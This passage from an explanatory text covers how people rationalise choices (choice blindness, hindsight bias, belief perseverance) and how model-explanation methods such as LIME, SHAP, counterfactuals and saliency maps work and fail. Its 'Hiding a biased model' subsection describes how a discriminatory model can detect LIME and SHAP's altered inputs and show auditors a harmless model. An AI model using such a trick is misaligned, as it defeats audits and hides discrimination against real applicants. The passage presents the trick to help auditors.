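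It seems that getting someone to defend a changed answer is much easier than getting them to act on it. Some of the Argentinians explained afterwards that the questions had not touched on what they really cared about in politics. (That was, of course, another reason given after the fact.)

### Noticing without saying so

Participants may notice a swap and say nothing, because many people are reluctant to tell a researcher that something is wrong with the experiment. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments that tested for this. A total of 64 participants chose between pictures on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture on eight trials. The researchers measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and asked them afterwards which pictures had been wrong.

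Participants mentioned between 56% and 60% of the swaps at the time. They later correctly identified an estimated 65.5% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils had also widened at unmentioned swaps. Eight of the ten people who never reported a swap in the first experiment said they had knowingly given reasons for a picture they had not chosen. Most of the ten had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

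This is the most serious challenge to choice blindness so far, but the 65.5% figure comes mainly from the first experiment, which used colour photographs of varied subjects. In the second, which was closer to the original study because it used black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not mentioned at the time, or 29%. They also wrongly picked out some unswapped pictures. The researchers acknowledge that a card trick or a hidden strip of paper is harder to see through than a computer that shows the wrong picture. The early experiments probably counted some people as blind who were only being polite, but it is hard to say how many.

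Other evidence suggests that politeness plays a part. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which people reported swaps more often when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Presumably people find it easier to point out a mistake to someone who seems likely to make one.

Rieznik and colleagues found something similar in their online data. People who had not corrected an altered answer were less confident in it than in comparable answers of their own, with average scores of 74 and 80 out of 100. The researchers propose that a separate, unconscious mechanism monitors Gazzaniga's interpreter. A simpler possibility is that some of these people felt something was wrong but did not bother to correct the answer.

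Noticing that the picture is wrong without saying so weakens the claim that people don't know what they chose, but it does less to restore trust in the reasons they give. Someone who notices and still explains why they picked it is producing a justification on request, and Johansson and colleagues' raters could not have told it from a sincere one.

### The parole judges

People often cite a study of Israeli parole hearings as a higher-stakes example. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges who took two food breaks a day. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. In the popular account, hungry judges refuse parole and then find legal reasons for the refusal.

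The order of the cases explains much of this pattern. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, found that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

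Scheduling may explain some of the remaining effect. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for unfavourable ones. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would end each session with mostly refusals, even if hunger did not influence them.

The study would provide little evidence about self-explanation even if the effect of breaks were real. Danziger and colleagues used records of rulings and their times, and did not measure how the judges explained their decisions. The data don't show whether a judge would have mentioned being tired, or whether the reasons given before lunch were worse than those given after it.

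### When people's accounts are reliable

Some philosophers think sceptics have asked introspection for something it was never supposed to provide. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning or remembering. A shopper may know that she compared the stockings and found the last pair the finest, without knowing that its position affected her judgement. This is a fair defence of introspection, but her account is little help to anyone who wants to know what caused the choice, because it leaves out the pair's position.

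People may also do better with help. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer guided participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. For those choices, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues agree that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but think they can become aware of it by attending to it in the right way. The detection rate doesn't prove the descriptions were accurate, because describing a choice at length probably also makes the chosen face easier to remember.

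The best recent evidence that self-reports can be accurate comes from ordinary choices that involve trading off several qualities, such as renting a home or picking a film. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people made such choices and then described how they had made them. The researchers used mathematical models to infer from the choices how people had weighed the options, and compared the results with the descriptions. People knew fairly well how they had decided.

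This is compatible with the stocking experiment because the qualities of a home are easy to see and everyone expects them to matter, whereas hardly anyone expects the order of items on a table to matter. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and when there were few other plausible causes. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim will correctly explain why they dislike the stranger.

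Training helps for the same reason. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers are taught how to weigh evidence, and they can describe their own weighting with at least some accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that these professionals are reciting the rules they learned and could have given much the same account before seeing any cases. If the account is correct, it may still be enough for a client who only wants to know what mattered in the decision.

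People's reports of their reasons get less accurate with time, because they forget what was present and fill the gaps with whatever usually matters. In experiments on think-aloud methods, people who described a task after finishing it forgot or invented a good deal, whichever task they had done. Even right after a decision, people are likely to overlook some types of cause. Nisbett and Wilson list the order in which things appeared, contrast with the previous item, tone of voice, and events that did not happen.

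A loan officer who follows the bank's written rules can therefore probably say truthfully that an applicant's debts were too high. But the officer can't reliably say whether the application suffered from coming after three excellent ones, or whether the applicant's manner on the phone affected the decision. The officer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the explanation is correct. Nisbett and Wilson predict that people will feel certain whenever one plausible cause stands out, even if it had no effect.

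## Plausible explanations for either of two opposite outcomes

People who can think of a good reason for an outcome can often think of one for the opposite outcome too. Psychologists have studied this by giving different groups the same facts with different endings, and by asking people to explain events that never happened.

### Findings that seem obvious either way

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed surveys of more than 600,000 American soldiers of the Second World War. Grogan-Kaylor reproduces three findings from Lazarsfeld's list in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*. Better educated men had more neurotic symptoms than less educated men. Men from the countryside were usually in better spirits than men from cities. Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands.

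Most readers can think of reasons for these statements. Farm work is hard, so army life would be less of a shock to a farmer, and Southerners grew up with hot weather. Lazarsfeld asked why anyone should spend money establishing such obvious facts, then said that every statement was the opposite of what the surveys had found. The real findings are just as easy to explain. For example, men from cities may be more used to crowds and bosses.

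Lazarsfeld's list was a trick in a book review, and he could pick items that worked well, but later researchers tested the idea on readers. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on rationality, Daphna Baratz showed students pairs of opposite findings, such as one saying that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times and another saying that they spend a smaller share. For both versions, students said they would have predicted the finding.

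Wong (1995), in *Research on Teaching*, tested 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area on 12 real findings about teaching methods. Some volunteers picked the real finding from a pair of opposites. Others read either the real finding or its opposite and rated how obvious it was. A third group read one version with an explanation. The volunteers could not always tell the findings from their opposites, and knowing more about teaching did not consistently help. The explanations tended to make the findings seem more obvious.

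### Four endings to one war

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003) describes a more careful test. Students in Israel read a short passage of twelve facts about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It said, for example, that the Gurkhas were brave but few in number, and that the British officers became cautious only after some painful defeats. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war ended, with a different ending for each group. The British won, so three of these groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

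| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Every ending seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened. The estimates in the last column add up to 171%, although only one of the four endings could have happened and all the students had the same twelve facts. Fischhoff got similar results with a near-riot in Atlanta and with two psychotherapy patients. Learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

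The students also rated each fact's relevance to the outcome on a seven-point scale. Among those who read the passage in Hebrew, the officers' late caution scored 5.8 in the group told that the British had won and 4.1 in the group told that the Gurkhas had. The fact that the campaign had begun without glory scored 4.6 in the first group and 5.9 in the second. Each group could find support for the outcome it was told by giving more weight to different facts.

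This is an example of hindsight bias, which Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define as the belief that an event was easier to predict than it seemed before anyone knew about it. In one of their examples, a company dismisses an employee after a year. Senior managers look back, find "warning signs", and give a poor evaluation to the manager who hired the employee. A bank could treat a loan officer the same way after a borrower defaults.

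Revising an estimate after learning what happened can be reasonable. Fischhoff points out that someone who knew of four very similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas had won, should expect Gurkha victories a little more often after hearing that they won a fifth. For a single war, nobody can say what the right estimate would have been.

Fischhoff's second experiment largely avoids this problem because its task had a right answer. Eighty students read the passages with an ending but had to answer as they would have done without knowing it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not known it. In the third experiment, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and those who had read an ending overshot by 8.7 points. Those students also gave more reasons for their judgements than students who had read no ending.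 Fischhoff suggests that knowing what happened may show people where to look for reasons and which ones to accept.

Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards. Someone who starts from the exit does not see where they could have got lost on the way in.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original was hard to replicate. The effect is probably real, but it may depend on the material and the participants.

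### How explaining something changes belief

Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz found in 1977 that people who explained how someone's life could have led to a particular outcome then thought that outcome more likely, even if it was imaginary.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested in *Perseverance of Social Theories* whether such a belief would survive if people learned that the evidence for it was fake. They gave Stanford students descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to a test about taking risks. For half the students, the successful firefighter was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. The students had to work out how risk-taking and success were related.

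In the second of two experiments, some of the students then wrote an explanation of the relationship they had found. They had no trouble explaining either version. The explanation could be that a firefighter must be willing to take necessary risks, or that a firefighter must avoid foolhardy and impulsive action.

The experimenters then told these students, and another group who had written nothing, that both firefighters were fictitious. They also said that other students had seen the opposite pattern and that the experimenters themselves did not know the true relationship. All the students then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new situations. The table shows the predicted percentage for good firefighters minus that for bad ones, so a positive number means the students expected good firefighters to take more risks.

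| | Cases favoured risk-takers | Cases favoured cautious people |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were fake | 42.1 | −38.5 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned | 37.1 | −30.5 |
| Wrote nothing, then learned | 26.1 | −9.9 |

Among students who never learned that the evidence was fake, the two versions led to predictions 81 points apart. Learning this reduced the gap to 36 points for students who had written nothing, but only to 68 for those who had written an explanation. Explaining the fake evidence seems to have preserved most of its influence.

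Each of the six groups had only ten students. The researchers measured belief in three ways, and the extra effect of explaining was not significant on one of the other two measures, though it was significant when they combined all three.

Anderson and colleagues think that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. Someone who has argued that firefighting requires courage no longer needs the two invented firefighters, because the argument still seems sound without them. In the first experiment, students who had stated a general principle of this kind kept more of their belief than those who had only described the two cases. The pattern was weaker in the second experiment, where it could have been due to chance.

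The students are unlikely to have misunderstood. In interviews afterwards, they could all correctly describe what the experimenters had told them, and none doubted it. But they felt that the relationship they had studied was the true one. One student who had seen the successful risk-taker warned the researchers that the experiment would fail because they could never convince anybody of the opposite relationship.

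Anderson and colleagues concede that it may be reasonable for an individual student to keep some of the belief, since thinking about firefighters could remind them of something relevant they already knew. But students were randomly assigned the cases they saw, and the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs, which can't both be true.

### Choosing the criteria after the candidate

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found in *Constructed Criteria* that people also adjust what counts as a good reason. Participants assessed an applicant for police chief who was either streetwise but had little formal education, or well educated but had little street experience. The applicant was a man in some versions and a woman in others. Participants also rated how important each quality was for the job.

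Participants considered education more important when the male applicant had it than when he did not, but they did not do this for the female applicant. A participant who preferred the educated man could honestly say that the job required education, and one who preferred the streetwise man could honestly say that it required experience. Either reason sounds impartial, and only a comparison between groups shows that the standard changed with the male applicant's qualifications.

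In a further experiment, participants who committed to the criteria before they knew the applicant's sex no longer favoured the man. People who have to state their criteria first can't adjust them afterwards to fit a preferred candidate.

### How much a plausible explanation proves

A plausible explanation can still be evidence that the stated cause is the real one. How strong that evidence is depends on how easily people could have produced the same explanation if the cause had been something else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

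odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (rate if the cause is real ÷ rate if it is not)

The "rate" is the probability that someone would offer a plausible explanation naming this cause.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cause is real. People offer a plausible explanation that names it 95% of the time if it is real and 90% of the time if it is not. Hearing the explanation then raises the odds only slightly, from 1 to 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability from 50% to 1.06 ÷ 2.06, or about 51%.

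Now suppose people offer the explanation only 20% of the time when the cause is not real. The factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75, and the probability rises to 4.75 ÷ 5.75, or about 83%. The explanation could be worded identically in both cases, so nobody can tell how much it proves just by reading it.

With rates of 0.95 and 0.90, even ten independent explanations would raise the probability only to about 63%. Explanations from people who share beliefs about causes are not independent, so in practice the figure would be lower.

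Failing to find a plausible explanation would be rare but more informative, so it deserves attention. The probability of failing is 5% if the cause is real and 10% if it is not, so a failure halves the odds that the cause is real and lowers its probability from 50% to 33%.

These rates are only illustrative. The experiments with opposite outcomes suggest that the second rate is often high, but none of them measured it.

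### Explaining a model's output

Suppose the forest refuses the 48-month loan, and a colleague asks the loan officer why. The officer answers that the term is too long. If the term was the main reason, the officer would very probably have said so. But a long loan looks risky to most bankers, so the officer would probably have given the same answer if the refusal had depended mainly on something else. Because the answer is nearly as likely in the second case as in the first, the colleague has learned little about the forest.

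In this case the officer is right, since loan length had the largest SHAP value. The answer was still weak evidence, because the officer did not get it from the model. The colleague may have already suspected the loan's length, and should include that suspicion in the starting odds. Hearing the same suspicion from someone with the same training is little reason to raise those odds.

The officer could improve the evidence by running the forest on copies of the application with shorter terms. If the length of the term had made no difference, the officer would normally see this and not blame it. This check makes the officer less likely to blame length wrongly, without making the explanation sound any better.

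The first rate can also be much lower than 95% for models, because the real causes of their outputs may sound absurd, like the "critical" credit history that helped the loan applicant. If a model's real causes yielded a plausible explanation only half the time and false ones did so 90% of the time, hearing a plausible explanation would lower the probability that it is true from 50% to 36%. Nobody knows how common this is, but it is a reason not to treat plausibility as even weak evidence that an explanation of a model's decision is true.

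Giving the explanation may also have made the officer more certain. If the officer made up a reason, someone with access to the forest could discover this by checking the reason against it, but that may not undo the officer's added confidence. Suppose the bank finds out that the score belonged to another customer's file. The officer's argument about long loans still seems sound, and the firefighter experiments suggest that it would continue to influence the officer's opinion of the applicant even after the score was corrected.

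Reading someone else's explanation can also make an outcome seem less surprising. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which participants had to make sense of a surprising event, such as someone oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. Those who were given an explanation (a power cut had stopped the alarm) found the event less surprising than those who had to think of their own. An applicant who receives a fluent letter explaining a refusal may likewise find it less surprising than one who has to guess the reason.

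Hindsight bias makes it hard to notice that an explanation could also have fit the opposite outcome. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats the bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they still have to learn. A developer who looks at a hundred outputs and finds a sensible reason for each may conclude that they understand the model well. Predicting the next hundred outputs before seeing them would be a better test.

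### Outcomes that are hard to explain

People can't explain everything equally well. The students who read that the Gurkha war ended in a stalemate with a peace settlement still put the chance of that outcome at only 27%. Only about 2% of Fischhoff's participants thought the outcome they had read about had been certain. The volunteers in Wong's study sometimes recognised the real finding.

The materials also made either outcome easy to explain. Anderson and colleagues chose a question on which most people can argue either side, and Fischhoff deliberately looked for events his students knew little about. With a model's output, it may be harder to explain both outcomes. If an applicant has no income, large debts and three recent defaults, a refusal is easy to explain but an approval is not. A plausible explanation of an approval would then deserve more weight, because it would be harder to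 invent.

The number of reasons people have to find also affects how likely an outcome seems to them. Munnich and colleagues describe another experiment on the Gurkha war, in which people listed thoughts about how it could have ended differently. Those who had to list two came to consider the other ending more likely, while those who had to list ten considered it less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the ending was implausible. In another experiment, on basketball, people who liked thinking hard benefited more from imagining that a different strong team had won the division than from imagining that a weak team had won it.

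*Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, a follow-up that used the firefighter cases, proposes that belief depends on how easily the arguments for each side come to mind. If so, explaining the opposite outcome should weaken belief in the first explanation. Slovic and Fischhoff tried this in 1977 with the results of scientific studies. People who explained how a study could have had the opposite result showed less hindsight bias, although the bias did not disappear.

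Munnich and colleagues found little bias in two similar experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Participants read about four studies, such as one on whether watching television at a young age delays language. Some learned the result, some learned the result and a reason for it, and some learned neither. Everyone then had to explain the opposite result, for instance why more television might reduce the risk of a delay.

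Learning the result did not reliably make this harder. It also had no consistent effect on how surprising the result seemed or whether participants expected another study to confirm it. The researchers suspect that explaining the opposite result had removed the bias before they could measure it. That would fit the earlier work, but they had no comparison group that skipped this step, so their materials may never have produced the bias.

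Few studies use real model outputs. The closest is probably the one by Kaur and colleagues, in which a data scientist accepted the unexplained jump in income at age 38. Nobody in that study saw the opposite pattern, so we cannot tell whether a sudden drop at 38 would have made just as much sense.

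## Explanations built from input features

A loan officer who blames the 48-month term without consulting the model is guessing. The software that produces feature attributions and counterfactual explanations does consult the model, which gives those explanations a better starting point. Most of this software feeds the model altered copies of a case, such as the same application with a shorter term, and records how the output changes. The explanation therefore depends on which copies the software makes and what it compares them with.

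### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output of any model by fitting a much simpler model around it. A complicated model may behave simply if one looks only at cases very close to the one in question, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres. LIME works in five steps:

1. Break the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
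2. Make thousands of copies with random parts missing. For a table of numbers, such as a loan application, add random noise to the values instead.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that uses only a few of the parts (ten, for example) and matches the recorded outputs as well as possible, especially for copies with large weights.

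The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises the sum, over all copies z, of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the original model and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D from the original. The user sets σ, which determines how far away a copy can be and still count.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to read, which used at most ten words to judge a book or film review. LIME found over 90% of the words these models had used. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's linear model may fit badly if the original model is very irregular even close to the case being explained. The choice of input parts can also rule out the right explanation. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of image patches will explain why, because the colour is everywhere.

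### Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way for partners to divide a joint profit. Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on this method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). In SHAP, the "profit" is the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for a baseline, which can be a single reference case or an average over many.

Imagine switching the features one at a time from their baseline values to the values in the case. Each switch changes the output, and the feature gets the credit or blame for that change. The amount can depend on which features have already switched, so the calculation averages over every possible order. The share of feature i is the sum, over all sets S of other features, of

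[ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features and |S| is the number in the set S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have switched and the rest have not. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in output when i then switches.

The 17 items in the loan case can be switched or left unswitched in 131,072 combinations. SHAP software therefore often estimates the shares from a sample of these combinations, or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model. One version, Kernel SHAP, follows LIME's procedure but uses weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

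The shares always add up to the difference between the case and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet three reasonable conditions: the shares must add up correctly, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof applies to any baseline, so users must choose one on other grounds.

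### One decision with opposite main reasons

Suppose a bank charges a late fee f(a,b) = a × b, where a is the number of days late and b is the charge per day in euros. A customer pays two days late at €3 a day, so the case is (2,3) and the fee is €6. The bank sends a warning letter whenever a fee reaches €5. The customer wants to know whether the letter was mainly due to the delay or the daily charge.

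With two features there are only two orders, so each feature's share is the average of two changes. The table shows the calculation for two baselines.

| | Baseline (1,0) | Baseline (0,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Change if a switches first | 2×0 − 1×0 = 0 | 2×2 − 0×2 = 4 |
| Change if a switches second | 2×3 − 1×3 = 3 | 2×3 − 0×3 = 6 |
| **Share of a (days late)** | (0 + 3) ÷ 2 = **1.5** | (4 + 6) ÷ 2 = **5** |
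| Change if b switches first | 1×3 − 1×0 = 3 | 0×3 − 0×2 = 0 |
| Change if b switches second | 2×3 − 2×0 = 6 | 2×3 − 2×2 = 2 |
| **Share of b (daily charge)** | (3 + 6) ÷ 2 = **4.5** | (0 + 2) ÷ 2 = **1** |

Both pairs of shares add up to 6, as they should, but the main reason is the daily charge with the first baseline and the delay with the second.

Neither baseline is wrong, because each suits a different question. The first is a customer who paid one day late at a bank that charges nothing, so the main difference is that this bank charges at all. If the baseline is instead a customer who paid on time at a bank that charges €2 a day, the main difference is being late. Neither of these customers paid a fee, so the baseline's output gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The choice depends on whom the customer who was charged wants to be compared with.

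LIME would give a third answer, because it fits a linear model to the fee close to (2,3). An extra day there adds €3 and an extra euro of daily charge adds €2, so the model's coefficients are about 3 and 2. They measure the effect of small changes, not each input's share of the €6.

None of the three answers shows the customer how to avoid the letter. Paying one day earlier would have cut the fee to €3, and a daily charge of €2 would have cut it to €4. Either change is enough, even where the table gives that feature the smaller share. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue more generally that SHAP and LIME explain a score, while the decision also depends on the limit. If an applicant's risk is 70% and the limit is 25%, a feature can add 20 percentage points without affecting the decision on its own.

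Lenders face the same choice of baseline. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to find the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that neither method uses the cutoff itself, and that it is unclear whether firms use either method. The two methods can give different principal reasons for the same applicant, and both would follow the commentary.

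The letter to the loan applicant may even have mixed two comparisons. SHAP normally uses the training data as its baseline, which includes people who turned out to be bad risks, but the letter compared the 48-month term with the average for approved applicants. Either comparison is reasonable, but the applicant couldn't have known that there were two.

### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual search looks for an altered copy of the case that gets the desired output and differs from the original as little as possible. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) leaves the model as it is and adjusts the copy x′ to minimise

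λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large if the model's output for the copy is far from the target y′. The second is the distance between the copy and the original case x. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Because a single search can get stuck, it repeats the search from several random starting points. The different results can serve as alternative explanations. This works well for neural networks, whose outputs change smoothly. A forest's output changes in jumps, so the software has to try out values instead.

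Someone has to decide how to measure distance, for example how many months of employment count as much as €1,000 of income. The researchers showed the effect of this choice with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, college grades and an entrance exam. For one white student with a below-average prediction, they searched for the nearest case with an average prediction.

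| Distance measure | College grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (The student's real values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for how much each feature varies | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, adjusted for how much each feature varies | 2.7 | 34.9 |

With the first measure, the student would need a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. With the last measure, better exam results alone would be enough. The researchers prefer that measure because it tends to change few features, which makes the explanation short.

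In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for the black students included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students, from the same network, left race unchanged. Counterfactuals can therefore provide evidence that a protected characteristic mattered, but a counterfactual that leaves it unchanged is no evidence that it didn't.

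A decision usually has several counterfactual explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a credit refusal that the system would have approved if any one of three pieces of information had been left out: the loan amount, the applicant's income or the credit score. All three explanations are true, so whoever writes to the applicant can choose which one to mention.

### Heat maps that hardly depend on the model

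For photographs, a feature attribution is usually a heat map (or saliency map), which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog. One highlights the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, yet they look almost the same. Rudin complains that researchers usually show only the map for the correct answer, which makes that map look like a good explanation. This is a single example, but it shows that a map can highlight the right part of a picture without explaining the classification.

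Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a more systematic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains what the model learned should change completely. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. Ordinary GradCAM passed the test, as did plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel.

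Integrated Gradients adds up such responses along a path from a baseline image. The bird in the test photograph remained visible in its map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But someone who only looked at the map would have missed that the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

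In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise which label went with which image. Some maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which uses no model, and its output closely resembled some of the maps.

Researchers have since adopted these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied the randomisation test to a new type of image classifier and found that its maps did change.

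But a method can pass this test and still fail to show what a model has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of each had the watermark, so it was no help. A third version had no watermarks.

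The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their score for telling the animals apart (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) was 0.92 on similar photographs and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer a clue. The researchers applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, to test photographs with and without the watermark.

When the watermark was present, all five methods gave its area roughly twice the average importance, regardless of the network's training data. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. The area's importance was highest for networks trained on data without watermarks.

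Some of these maps may still have been right about the individual output, since the watermark did affect networks trained without it, slightly reducing their accuracy. But developers usually look at such a map to find out whether the model has learned to rely on the watermark, and the map is almost no help with that. Clark and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the finding doesn't directly apply to loan applications.

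### Methods that disagree

Developers often use several attribution methods on the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with these methods, and 21 said they had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

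Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models for tables, text and images. The explanations differed more for text than for tables. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. For photographs, the correlation between LIME and SHAP was 0.90 when both used large patches. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and a related method, SmoothGrad, was 0.001.

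The late fee example shows that methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. The way people choose between them is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

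*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare developers some confusion, but methods that agree can all be misleading, as the five methods in the watermark experiment were.

### Hiding a biased model

Because LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies, a dishonest company can build a model that recognises the copies. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), using data on criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German loan applicants. An ordinary classifier could learn to tell real records from altered ones because random alterations often produce combinations of values that rarely occur in real life.

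They combined this detector with two models. The first classified real records purely by race, or by gender for the loans. The second classified altered copies by something harmless, such as repayments as a share of the applicant's income. LIME and SHAP mostly tested the harmless model, so their explanations looked unbiased while the system discriminated in its decisions about real people.

Researchers were still working on defences in 2025, for instance in *SHLIME*. An auditor who suspects this trick would do better to compare the decisions for real men and women, because a simple count would reveal a lender that decides by gender alone. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* likewise recommends large-scale statistics over explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias.

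### What attributions cannot tell

Even when the lender is honest, a feature attribution may not show what would happen if an applicant changed something. Suppose a model estimates a risk of 20% for a 12-month loan and 70% for a 48-month loan to the same person. With the 12-month loan as the baseline, the attribution assigns the full difference of 50 percentage points to loan length, since nothing else differs.

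This share is the same whatever the model predicts for other loan lengths. In one model, the risk may rise steadily with each month. In another, it may reach 80% at 42 months and then fall to 70% at 48. An applicant who shortens the loan from 48 months to 45 lowers the risk in the first model and raises it in the second. The applicant can't tell from the attribution of +50 which model applies.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties: the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, and if the model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

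Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide which of two ways a model behaves near a case, for example whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Call the guaranteed rate of correct answers p if the model behaves the first way and q if it behaves the second way. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so using the attribution is not guaranteed to be better than guessing. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the case being explained, but differ further away by just enough that both get the same attribution.

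This worst-case result applies only to models flexible enough to take such shapes, which excludes linear models, for example. Explanations might also work better on ordinary trained networks than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each, picked 20 cases and varied features by up to 10% of their range to see how the outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether an increase would raise the output and at finding the features that mattered locally. On tabular data, simpler methods such as LIME and plain gradients could do better. On images, no method did much better than chance.

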